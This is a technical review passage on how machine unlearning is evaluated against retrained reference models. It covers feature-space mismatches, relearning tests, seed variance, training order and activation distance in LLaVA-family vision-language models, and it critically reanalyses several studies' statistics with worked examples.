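The proof uses directions in feature space that the output layer ignores. Suppose that a network has three features and two remaining classes:

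truck = h₁ + h₂
ship = h₂ + h₃

The retrained model gives a car the features (3, 3, 0), so it scores 6 for "truck" and 3 for "ship". An unlearned model gives the same car (5, 1, 2), which also scores 6 and 3. The features differ by (2, −2, 2), and this difference adds nothing to either score. In general, if W is the matrix of output weights and z is a non-zero vector with Wz = 0, then

W(h + z) = Wh + Wz = Wh.

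A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 computes ten class scores from 512 features, so the features can change in at least 502 independent directions without changing the scores.

A probe can use information in the features that the output layer ignores. In the example, suppose both models give trucks the features (4, 4, 0) and ships the features (0, 4, 4). Then h₁ − h₂ + h₃ is 0 for trucks, for ships and for the retrained model's cars, but 6 for the unlearned model's cars. Anyone who computed this value from the unlearned model's features could identify every car, even though the two models' outputs are identical.

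The theorem only shows that such a model can exist. It gives no reason to think that a particular unlearning method produces one. Yong and colleagues call the theorem modest, and they needed the experiments to show that real methods leave mismatched features.

CKA on forgotten images would also miss this counterexample, because the proof shifts the features of all forgotten images by the same vector, and centring removes such a shift. Yong and colleagues' other measurements partly cover this gap. One of them is the cosine similarity between the average change in features from the original model to the unlearned model and the average change from the original model to a retrained one.

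For forgotten images, this cosine ranged from 0.934 to 0.960 among retrained models. It was 0.925 for SCRUB and 0.884 for SSD, so both methods shifted airplane images in roughly the same direction as retraining does. For retained images, the cosine ranged from 0.44 to 0.65 among retrained models but was −0.28 for SCRUB and −0.34 for SSD, so both methods shifted the other nine classes in a direction that retraining would not. In a related comparison with a single retrained model, SCRUB's shift on retained images was also 4.6 times as large as retraining's.

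The control's result was inconclusive here. Its cosine on forgotten images was 0.956, which is inside the published range, but it fell outside the range in 18% of the draws. With six measurements and one control, it is hard to estimate how often the procedure would wrongly reject a correctly retrained model. Testing each of the ten models against the other nine would have given ten more controls without further training.

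Yong and colleagues also argue that the leftover mismatch is concentrated along the direction in which retraining moves the forgotten class. They projected the features onto that direction and computed CKA. Since projecting onto any single direction might give a low score, they repeated the calculation with two sets of controls: 100 random directions and the directions between pairs of retrained models. For the original model, POUR-P and POUR-D, the score was lower than for both sets of controls. SSD's score was about average for a random direction, and SCRUB's mismatch was no more concentrated along the retraining direction than along others. The claim therefore fits models that keep most of the original features, as expected, since the original model has not moved along the retraining direction at all.

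### Relearning from five images

To test whether the mismatch has practical consequences, Yong and colleagues fine-tuned models on five airplane images and counted the epochs, or passes over those images, until each model recognised at least 90% of test airplanes.

| Model | Runs that recovered | Epochs needed | Retained accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 7 of 10 | 44–48 | 36–58% |
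| SSD | 3 of 3 | 25–35 | 79–83% |
| POUR-D | 2 of 3 | 15–16 | 77–78% |
| SCRUB | 3 of 3 | 4–5 | 0% |
| Amnesiac | 0 of 3 | – | – |

Retained accuracy matters because the fine-tuning used only airplanes, so a model can pass the 90% mark by calling every picture an airplane. SCRUB's retained accuracy of 0% suggests that it did this. Its recovery in four epochs is therefore not evidence of hidden knowledge. The retrained models probably overused the airplane label too, since they lost about half their accuracy on the other classes.

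SSD's result is more convincing. It recovered sooner than any retrained model and kept about 80% accuracy on the other classes, so it could still tell airplanes from most other things. There were only three runs, but in a test that mixed in retained images, Muizz and colleagues also found that SSD relearned a class much faster than retrained models.

Amnesiac's results are hard to reconcile with the argument that a feature mismatch implies recoverable information. Its CKA with the retrained models was only 0.087, one of the largest mismatches in the experiment, yet none of its three runs recovered. POUR-D and SSD had two of the smallest mismatches and recovered early. The size of the mismatch therefore does not predict how easily a model relearns the class.

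The fine-tuning result also does not show that Amnesiac removed the class. The linear probe recognised 74.7% of airplanes from its features, compared with 45.1% for the retrained model. The probe had 5,000 labelled airplanes and could fit new output weights from scratch, whereas fine-tuning had only five images and had to start from the weights that Amnesiac left. Fine-tuning may have failed because those weights point so far away from the airplane features that a short run could not realign them. Relearning would be difficult with the logit mask for a similar reason. Yong and colleagues describe the result only as a failure to recover within their training budget, which seems right.

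Their broader claim that these mismatches lead to a risk of recovery holds for SSD and POUR-D. Testing it for other methods requires attempting the recovery, preferably in more than one way.

### Retained records as a baseline

Cosma and Finke, who compare the unlearned and retrained models' penultimate features record by record, use retained records as the baseline. Their main measure subtracts the cosine similarity that a typical retained record reaches:

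M₂ = mean of cos(h_u(x), h_r(x)) over forgotten records − median of cos(h_u(x), h_r(x)) over retained records

If forgetting has worked, the forgotten records should match the retrained model as well as the retained ones do, and M₂ should be zero. A negative value means the forgotten records match less well, which Cosma and Finke interpret as a remaining trace.

They trained small networks with two hidden layers on ten tabular datasets, including census incomes, bank marketing and medical records. Each forget set was a random 1%, 5% or 10% of the records. They tested gradient ascent, NegGrad+, fine-tuning and SCRUB with ten seeds per dataset. On average, all four methods passed the usual checks on accuracy and membership inference.

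M₂ was negative in all 12 combinations of method and forget-set size. Ten of the 12 effects were significant under a statistical model that allows for similarities between runs on the same dataset. The effects were tiny, between −0.0008 and −0.0047 on a scale where perfect similarity is 1. Cosma and Finke did not show that an outsider who sees only a model's outputs could exploit them.

Most of the effect depends on comparing one group's mean with the other group's median. The table gives M₂ in thousandths, first as defined and then using the mean for both groups.

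| Method | 1% forgotten, median | 1% forgotten, mean | 10% forgotten, median | 10% forgotten, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | −0.77 | +0.40 | −1.67 | −0.17 |
| NegGrad+ | −4.70 | −2.42 | −1.71 | −0.06 |
| Fine-tuning | −1.12 | +0.13 | −2.10 | −0.64 |
| SCRUB | −1.21 | −0.01 | −2.07 | −0.61 |

In a simpler test that pools all the runs, all 12 combinations were significant with the median baseline but only 3 with the mean baseline, and 5 of the 12 changed sign between the two.

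Cosma and Finke prefer the median for retained records because a few of them match the retrained model badly and pull the mean down. But forgotten records may include such cases too, and M₂ uses the mean for those. Suppose that in both groups nine records in ten have a similarity of 0.999 and the tenth has 0.979. The mean is 0.997 and the median is 0.999, so M₂ is −0.002, about the size of the published effects, even though the two groups are identical.

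Their check on the baseline does not settle this, because it compared retrained models with different seeds, while each unlearned model shared a seed with its retrained reference. They computed M₂ for 45 pairs of retrained models per dataset, and the values centred on zero. With a shared seed, nearly all similarities are just below 1, so outliers can only be lower. Pairs with different seeds are probably less similar and need not be skewed in the same way. A closer control would compare two models with the same seed, neither trained on the forgotten records.

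M₂ also depends on how the networks were trained. In the main experiments, every training step used the whole dataset. When Cosma and Finke switched to small batches, which nearly all image classifiers use, M₂ became positive for three of the four methods and was indistinguishable from zero for NegGrad+. They conclude that differences in batch order invalidate the calibration. The evidence for leftover traces in these experiments is therefore weak, though subtracting a baseline measured on retained records is still sensible.

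Cosma and Finke's results show why a fixed pass mark is a poor substitute for a retrained model. Under a common rule, a membership inference attack should be right about 50% of the time after unlearning, and they allowed 5 points either way. With 1% of a German credit dataset forgotten, only ten records, the attack was right 70% of the time on models retrained without those records, so correct retraining would have failed the rule.

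### Training seeds and unlearning seeds

The spread among retrained models is only part of the randomness in an unlearning experiment, because the original model also depends on a seed. *Deep Unlearn* (2024) applied each unlearning method to original models from ten seeds. Lanyon and colleagues extended this to 75 training seeds and ran each method on every model with ten different unlearning seeds.

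They split the variance of a result into a part from training and a part from unlearning. With I original models and J unlearning runs on each, the variance of the average result is

(1/I) · (σ²_train + σ²_unlearn / J).

More unlearning runs on the same original model reduce only the variance between runs. For UNSIR's forget accuracy, the variance averaged about 38.6 between original models and 22.9 between runs on the same model. The average of ten UNSIR runs on one original model would have a standard deviation of about √(38.6 + 2.3) ≈ 6.4 percentage points. Running UNSIR once on each of ten original models would reduce this to √(61.5/10) ≈ 2.5 points. Most published experiments use a single original model.

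The seed affects some unlearning methods much more than others. Random labels and LFSSD gave practically the same forget accuracy with every seed. SSD's result depended on the code. Lanyon and colleagues found that the published implementation averages gradients within a batch before squaring them, so a weight's importance depends on how the images are grouped. Correcting this made SSD deterministic, but its forget accuracy then varied between training seeds with an average variance of 455, equivalent to a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points. They had kept the old settings, which may not suit the corrected method, so this probably overstates how much a well-tuned SSD would vary.

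In the face-recognition experiments of Andreou and colleagues, accuracy varied less across retrained models than across most unlearned models. The standard deviation of accuracy on retained people was 0.12 points across retrained ResNet-18s. Similar accuracy on retained people does not show whether the retrained models make the same predictions for a forgotten person.

In the same experiments, the results for random forget sets varied widely across seeds. The gap in forget accuracy between retraining a ResNet-18 and fine-tuning it with random labels was 49 points, with a standard deviation of 34 points over ten seeds. For SSD on a vision transformer, the gap was 55 points, with a standard deviation of 38. The small forget set also changed with each seed, which must account for some of the variation.

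Activation distance varied much less across seeds when the task was to forget a person. Averaged over five people, its standard deviation was at most 0.04, while the methods' average distances for ResNet-18 ranged from 0.49 to 0.99. A different seed would therefore change few of the methods' rankings.

A distance with a small standard deviation can still be wrong. For photographs of retained people, the reported distance between the fine-tuned and retrained ResNet-18s was 1.04, with a standard deviation that rounds to zero. By the stated formula, the distance could not have exceeded about 1.01, because both models labelled at least 97% of those photographs correctly, and two models with the same top label are always less than 1 apart.

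### The order of earlier training

All these comparisons assume that the retrained models share one training recipe. Yu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* that when training happens in stages, *local* unlearning methods cannot reliably reach the retrained reference. Local methods, of which gradient ascent is the standard example, use only gradients computed on the forget set.

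Suppose that two models train on the same datasets in a different order and end with slightly different weights. Someone then applies the same local method to both without knowing their histories. Yu and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, gradient ascent drives the two models apart. The setting is linear regression with more parameters than data points. If Δ₀ is the initial difference between the two sets of weights, the difference after t steps is

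Δ_t = (I + M)^t Δ₀, with M = (2η/k) XᵀX,

where I is the identity matrix, X holds the k forgotten inputs and η is the step size. The part of the difference that affects predictions on the forgotten inputs grows exponentially. Once the two models' predictions are far enough apart, at most one of them can be close to any given retrained model.

The simplest case has one weight w and one forgotten example with input 1 and target 0. The loss is w², so a gradient-ascent step with η = 0.1 multiplies w by 1.2. If the two training orders left weights of 1.0 and 1.1, ten steps turn them into 6.2 and 6.8, and twenty steps into 38.3 and 42.2. The gap grows from 0.1 to 3.8, but the weights grow by the same factor, so the second is still 10% larger than the first. Much of the divergence in the theorem comes from gradient ascent on a loss with no upper limit, which would ruin either model if run for long.

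Yu and colleagues therefore also tested language models after short unlearning runs. They fine-tuned five Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, in four stages that taught instruction following, facts about fictitious authors, school mathematics, and refusal of unsafe requests. They placed the refusal stage first, second, third or last and kept the other three in the same order. They then made every model unlearn the refusals with gradient ascent or one of two gentler variants.

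The position of the refusal stage in training had a large effect. After one pass of gradient ascent on the smallest Llama model, the average log-probability of a refusal fell by 7.9 if the model had learned refusals first, but by only 0.2 if it had learned them last. The most recently learned material was the slowest to unlearn in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method. Changes in accuracy on mathematics problems also differed by more than 20 percentage points between training orders.

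The training order also affected how far the forgetting spread. In a smaller experiment, Yu and colleagues taught a Llama model two wordings of each unsafe answer, along with a refusal, in six different orders, then made it unlearn one of the wordings. With four of the orders, only that wording became less likely, but with the other two, both did.

If the refusal stage is left out of the main language-model experiment, all four training orders become the same three-stage recipe and share one retrained reference. Yu and colleagues did not train that reference, but the four models cannot all match it if they differ by more than repeated runs of one recipe do. Gaps like 7.9 against 0.2 make it likely that they differ by that much. The case for a shared reference is weaker for the theorem, which compares A followed by B with B followed by A. Each order should arguably have its own reference,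 so two models that end up apart could both be right.

They conclude that an unlearning method for models trained in stages can have at most two of three properties: using only the forget set, ignoring the model's training history, and matching a retrained model. This conclusion does not extend to methods that also use retained data, such as SCRUB, fine-tuning and TREW. It also does not directly cover classifiers trained from random weights in a single stage, like most of the CIFAR-10 networks here.

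It is more relevant to classifiers that start from ImageNet weights. These classifiers learn the class to be forgotten in the last stage of training, and the language models were usually slowest to unlearn data from that stage. For a fair comparison, the retrained references for such a classifier have to start from the same pretrained weights, go through the same later stages in the same order, and differ only in their seed.

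## Vision-language models that approach the retrained scores and leave its activations

A vision-language model answers questions about images. Developers usually build one by joining a pretrained image encoder to a pretrained language model and fine-tuning the result. A retrained reference normally repeats only the fine-tuning. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (Khan, Laga and Sohel, 2026) compared 234 unlearned models with such references. The data to be forgotten were individual questions, not a class of images.

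### Models, scores and activations

Khan and colleagues fine-tuned three pretrained models of the LLaVA family on multiple-choice questions from MMBench and ScienceQA. They used *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which freezes the pretrained weights and trains small matrices added to them. They trained the original model on all the questions and the retrained model on all but the 100 questions in the forget set, using the same pretrained weights and recipe for both.

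They then applied six unlearning methods to each original model at three learning rates, producing 18 unlearned models per original. LLaVA-1.5-7B and BakLLaVA each had three seeds on each collection, and a Qwen-based model had one seed on MMBench only, which makes 13 originals and 234 unlearned models.

Their first comparison uses only accuracy. Up to a constant factor, the distance between an unlearned model's scores and the retrained model's is

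D = |FA − FA*| + |RA − RA*|

where FA and RA are forget and retain accuracy, and the stars mark the retrained model. The target for forget accuracy is far from zero, because the retrained models could infer 77% to 85% of the forgotten answers from other knowledge. On MMBench, the original LLaVA answered 99% of the forget set correctly and the retrained one about 81%. An unlearned model at 84% has closed most of that gap. One at 40% has overshot, and its forget accuracy is now further from the target than the original's.

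The second comparison is activation distance. Khan and colleagues give both models the image and the question without the answer, then average the output of the language model's second-to-last decoder layer over all token positions. They compute the L2 distance between the two models' averages and take the mean over the forget set.

Averaging LLaVA's activations over positions shrinks a change confined to the last position, where the model produces its answer, by a factor of several hundred. LLaVA turns an image into 576 tokens, many more than a typical multiple-choice question needs. If the image comes first, as it usually does in LLaVA prompts, the activations at those positions cannot depend on the question, because each position receives information only from earlier ones. Most of the average therefore reflects how the model processes the image.

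### Checks before measuring any distance

The distance between an original and a retrained model is informative only if the forget set affected the original. Khan and colleagues therefore require the original's forget accuracy to exceed the retrained model's by at least 15 percentage points. MLLMU-Bench, a collection of questions about fictitious people, missed this threshold with a gap of 13 points. The Qwen-based model had a gap of 14 points on ScienceQA, so the main experiments omit that combination.

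Poor memorisation seems to be common in this field. In *Before Forgetting, Learn to Remember*, Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned LLaVA on MLLMU-Bench and a similar benchmark, and found that the model seldom reproduced the personal details it was later supposed to forget. MLLMU-Bench has one image and one question per person. In a test with a single fictitious person, recall improved considerably as the number of training questions rose from 20 towards 200.

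MMBench also contains duplicates, with only 1,175 unique questions in its 4,377 rows, so a random split puts about half of the forget questions in the retain set as well. The "retrained" model then trains on those questions too, and its similarity to the original model is unrelated to unlearning.

Scoring can also hide memorisation, and errors in the training code can prevent it. A lenient scorer and a score based on word overlap each hid most of the gap between the original and retrained models. Khan and colleagues deliberately introduced two coding errors: training for only one epoch, and computing the loss on the whole prompt instead of the answer alone. In both cases training finished normally, but the model had not memorised the forget set.

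In an earlier version of the study, four unlearning methods were tested on the UnLOK-VQA benchmark. The resulting models still answered every forget question correctly, yet their activation distances from the retrained model varied about threefold, from 64 to 188.

### Closer in accuracy, farther in activations

Khan and colleagues call an unlearned model *healthy* if it still answers at least 70% of the retained questions correctly, and *collapsed* otherwise. Of the 234 models, 170 were healthy. The table shows how many of the healthy models ended closer to the retrained model than the original model was. The original model received no unlearning, so it serves as the baseline.

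| Measure | Closer than the original | Share of 170 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy scores (D) | 132 | 78% |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 65 | 38% |
| Activation distance | 11 | 6% |

The other 159 models moved farther from the retrained model in activation space. Even if all 11 exceptions were among the 132 models that improved on accuracy, the remaining 121 approached the retrained scores while moving away from the retrained activations. None of the 11 was more than 2.2% closer to those activations than the original model was. The median model was 13% to 31% farther away, depending on the network and the collection.

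The results change little with the retain accuracy required to count a model as healthy. With cut-offs between 60% and 80%, 75% to 84% of models are closer to the retrained model in accuracy, and 93% to 94% are farther from it in activations.

Jensen–Shannon divergence compares the models' predicted probabilities. By this measure, 49 of 85 healthy models had moved closer to the retrained model on ScienceQA, but only 16 of 85 had on MMBench. Unlearning can therefore bring a model's predictions closer to the retrained model's while moving its activations further away.

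### Why the activation distance grew

Every method starts from the original model, which is already some distance from the retrained one. Khan and colleagues attribute the result to gradient-based unlearning on the forget set not moving the model in the direction of the retrained one.

The linear model of Yu and colleagues offers some theoretical support. In that setting, gradient steps on the forget set change the weights only along directions spanned by the forgotten inputs, so they leave any difference from the retrained model perpendicular to those directions unchanged. Suppose a model with two weights must output 1 for the retained input (1, 0) and 3 for the forgotten input (1, 1). Starting from zero, training on both inputs gives the weights (1, 2), while training on the retained input alone gives (1, 0). An unlearning method that starts at (1, 2) and can move only along (1, 1) matches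 the retrained model's output on the forgotten input when it reaches (0, 1). This reduces the distance to the retrained weights from 2 to about 1.41, the smallest distance the method can reach.

This explains why a method might never reach the retrained model, but not why it would end up farther away, since matching the forgotten output shortens the distance in the example.

Another possible explanation is that light fine-tuning leaves the original and retrained models so close together that almost any further update adds distance. They share pretrained weights, a training recipe and nearly all their data. On MMBench's forget questions, the original LLaVA scored 99% and the retrained model 81%, so the two must have given the same answer to between 80% and 82% of the questions before any unlearning. In class unlearning, by contrast, the original and retrained models seldom agree on the forgotten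 class.

The geometry makes this explanation testable. Let r be the original model's distance from the retrained model on some question, s the size of the change that unlearning makes to the activations, and θ the angle between that change and the direction towards the retrained model. The new distance is

√(r² + s² − 2rs cos θ)

which is smaller than r only if cos θ > s/(2r). For a change half as large as the original gap, the cosine has to exceed 0.25. LLaVA-1.5-7B has 4,096 numbers per position in this layer, and the cosine between two random directions in that many dimensions is typically about 0.016. A change in an unrelated direction is therefore almost perpendicular, and the new distance is about √(r² + s²).

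A perpendicular change would have to be between 0.53 and 0.85 times the original gap to produce the median increases of 13% to 31%. If the two models' activations had been nearly identical at the start, the increases should have been much larger. For example, a perpendicular change three times the size of the gap would more than triple the distance. The simplest version of the alternative explanation therefore fits these results poorly. The gap was probably large enough for a method that moved activations toward the retrained model's to close much of it.

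The methods need not have moved systematically away from the retrained model, because an edit in an unrelated direction would also increase the activation distance. Accuracy is much easier to improve. The original model's accuracy on the forget set is known to be too high, so a method only has to lower it without overshooting or harming the other scores.

Part of the gap may also be impossible for any unlearning method to close. Leaving out 100 questions changes the training batches, which shifts the activations in ways that have little to do with the content of those questions. Suppose the forgotten content accounts for a difference of 3 and this randomness for a perpendicular difference of 4. The models are then 5 apart, and removing the content perfectly would still leave them 4 apart. If the content accounted for only 1, removing it perfectly would reduce the distance by only 3%, from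 4.12 to 4. Comparing several retrained models, as in *Erased, but Not Gone*, would show how much of the distance is ordinary seed variation.

Results from *Benchmarking Unlearning for Vision Transformers* also suggest that unlearning has little to gain when the original model is already close to the retrained one. The networks started from ImageNet weights, and the forget sets were selections of individual images. One of the paper's scores combines accuracy with membership inference and equals 1 for a perfect match with the retrained model. For a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10, SalUn lowered this score from the original model's 0.83 to 0.77. On the harder CIFAR-100, SalUn raised it from 0.54 to 0.71.

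The choice of layer could also increase the distance. In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), a fine-tuned language model and its unlearned version had very similar activations through the first two-thirds of their layers and diverged sharply only near the end. If LLaVA behaves the same way, unlearning changes its activations most at the second-to-last decoder layer.

Small fine-tuned updates do not explain the divergence in general, because Kim and colleagues found a similar mismatch between outputs and features in image classifiers trained from scratch. For the vision-language models, a useful control would be random edits of the same size as the unlearning edits. If random edits left the models equally far from the retrained one, the unlearning methods' directions would be no better than chance.

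### A detector of damage

Khan and colleagues computed each measure's Spearman correlation with D to find out which measures track closeness to the retrained scores. Spearman correlation compares rankings and runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. The membership score measures how far an attack's accuracy is from chance.

| Measure | Correlation with D, all models | Correlation with D, healthy models |
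|---|---|---|
| Activation distance | 0.58 | −0.07 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.36 | −0.19 |
| Membership inference | −0.14 | −0.23 |

Over all the models, activation distance looks like a fairly good guide. Once the collapsed models are gone, the relation disappears.

Suppose, for example, that four healthy models have D values of 0.02, 0.05, 0.08 and 0.11 and activation distances of 12, 10, 13 and 11. The rank correlation between the two lists is zero. Adding two collapsed models with D values of 0.6 and 0.8 and activation distances of 30 and 40 raises the correlation to 0.71, although the distance still doesn't help identify the best healthy model.

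In these experiments, activation distance therefore mainly detects damage, which is of limited use because retain accuracy detects the same damage directly and without a retrained model. Jensen–Shannon divergence has the same weakness, and its correlation was lower to begin with. The lower correlation may be partly due to its narrow range. For BakLLaVA, most values lay between 0.011 and 0.03, which makes it hard to rank models.

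Activation distance did not track D among healthy models, but it tended to be larger when forget accuracy was lower (a correlation of −0.57). Jensen–Shannon divergence also tended to be larger (−0.66), while D was usually smaller. The relation between forget accuracy and D is partly built in, since D includes forget accuracy. The other two relations could partly reflect the strength of the update, because a stronger update tends to lower forget accuracy and move the activations further. When Khan and colleagues held the learning rate fixed, the correlation between forget accuracy and activation distance remained at the middle rate (−0.51) but was not significant at the lowest or the highest.

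Prediction agreement was consistent with the activation results. On test questions that no model had trained on or unlearned, models with lower forget accuracy gave the same answer as the retrained model less often, even as their forget accuracy approached its target. The correlation between forget accuracy and agreement was between 0.91 and 0.95 in every main setting, and still between 0.68 and 0.89 among healthy models.

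### Reordering the answer options

To test whether forgotten answers could be recovered, Khan and colleagues reordered the answer options, which changed the correct answer's letter but not its content.

Rotating the answer options by one or two places lowered the original LLaVA's forget accuracy on MMBench from 99% to 88% but did not change the retrained model's. Across LLaVA and BakLLaVA, the gap between original and retrained models shrank from 18–21 points to 5–11. Much of what the original models had memorised was the order of the options, so unlearning such a model mostly tests whether it forgets that order.

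They therefore trained new LLaVA models on four rotations of every question and kept the reversed order for testing. They used a quarter as many epochs, so each question still appeared about eight times. The gap was now 14 points even on reversed questions, which suggests that the models had learned the content. They then produced 36 more unlearned models, of which 26 were healthy. Only one of those 26 was closer to the retrained activations than the original model was.

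The recovery rate covers only the forget questions that a model gets wrong in the original order. It is the share of those questions that the model gets right in every other order tested.

| Collection | Unlearned models | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | 25% | 6% |
| MMBench | 9% | 7% |

On ScienceQA, the unlearned models seem to have suppressed some answers without losing the knowledge behind them. At the two higher learning rates, every method had a higher recovery rate than the retrained model. The activation result was almost the same on both collections, but only ScienceQA showed clear recovery, so moving away from the retrained model's activations did not predict recoverable answers.

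The 6% baseline rests on very little data. The retrained model gets only about 15 to 23 of the 100 forget questions wrong, so 6% probably means that it recovered one question. Even if its true recovery rate were 25%, it would recover at most one of 17 questions about 5% of the time.

The two rates also cover different questions. The retrained model gets wrong only the questions it could not answer from other knowledge. An unlearned model that gets 40 questions wrong must have failed on many that the retrained model answers correctly. If it later recovers those answers, unlearning had suppressed an ability, but that ability may not have come from the forget set. A fairer test would use only the questions that the retrained model gets wrong.

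### One reference and a hundred questions

Each comparison uses only one retrained model, trained with one seed. If a second retrained model were also farther from the first than the original model is, the count of 159 would be much weaker evidence. The 170 healthy models are also not independent, since many share an original and differ only in method or learning rate. Khan and colleagues therefore report counts without a significance test.

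Unlearning questions also differs from unlearning classes because the retrained model usually answers the forgotten questions correctly anyway. Even a model that has forgotten nothing will therefore almost always have high agreement with it on the forget set.

The reference also repeats only the last stage of training, as it does for classifiers that start from ImageNet weights. Yoon and colleagues accept such substitutes when full retraining is infeasible, provided that researchers use the strongest reasonable one and say what it is. Khan and colleagues say what theirs is, and they chose fine-tuned knowledge because it made a matching reference possible.

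Forgetting may be easier in that setting. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared facts a model had learned in fine-tuning with facts it knew from pretraining. Under the same unlearning settings, accuracy on the fine-tuned facts dropped sharply within the first epoch, while accuracy on the pretrained facts declined much more slowly. Restoring the weights from before fine-tuning would also remove the fine-tuned facts, although the model would lose what it learned from the retained questions too. No such earlier model is available for pretrained facts, and Chew and colleagues had to judge forgetting without a retrained reference.
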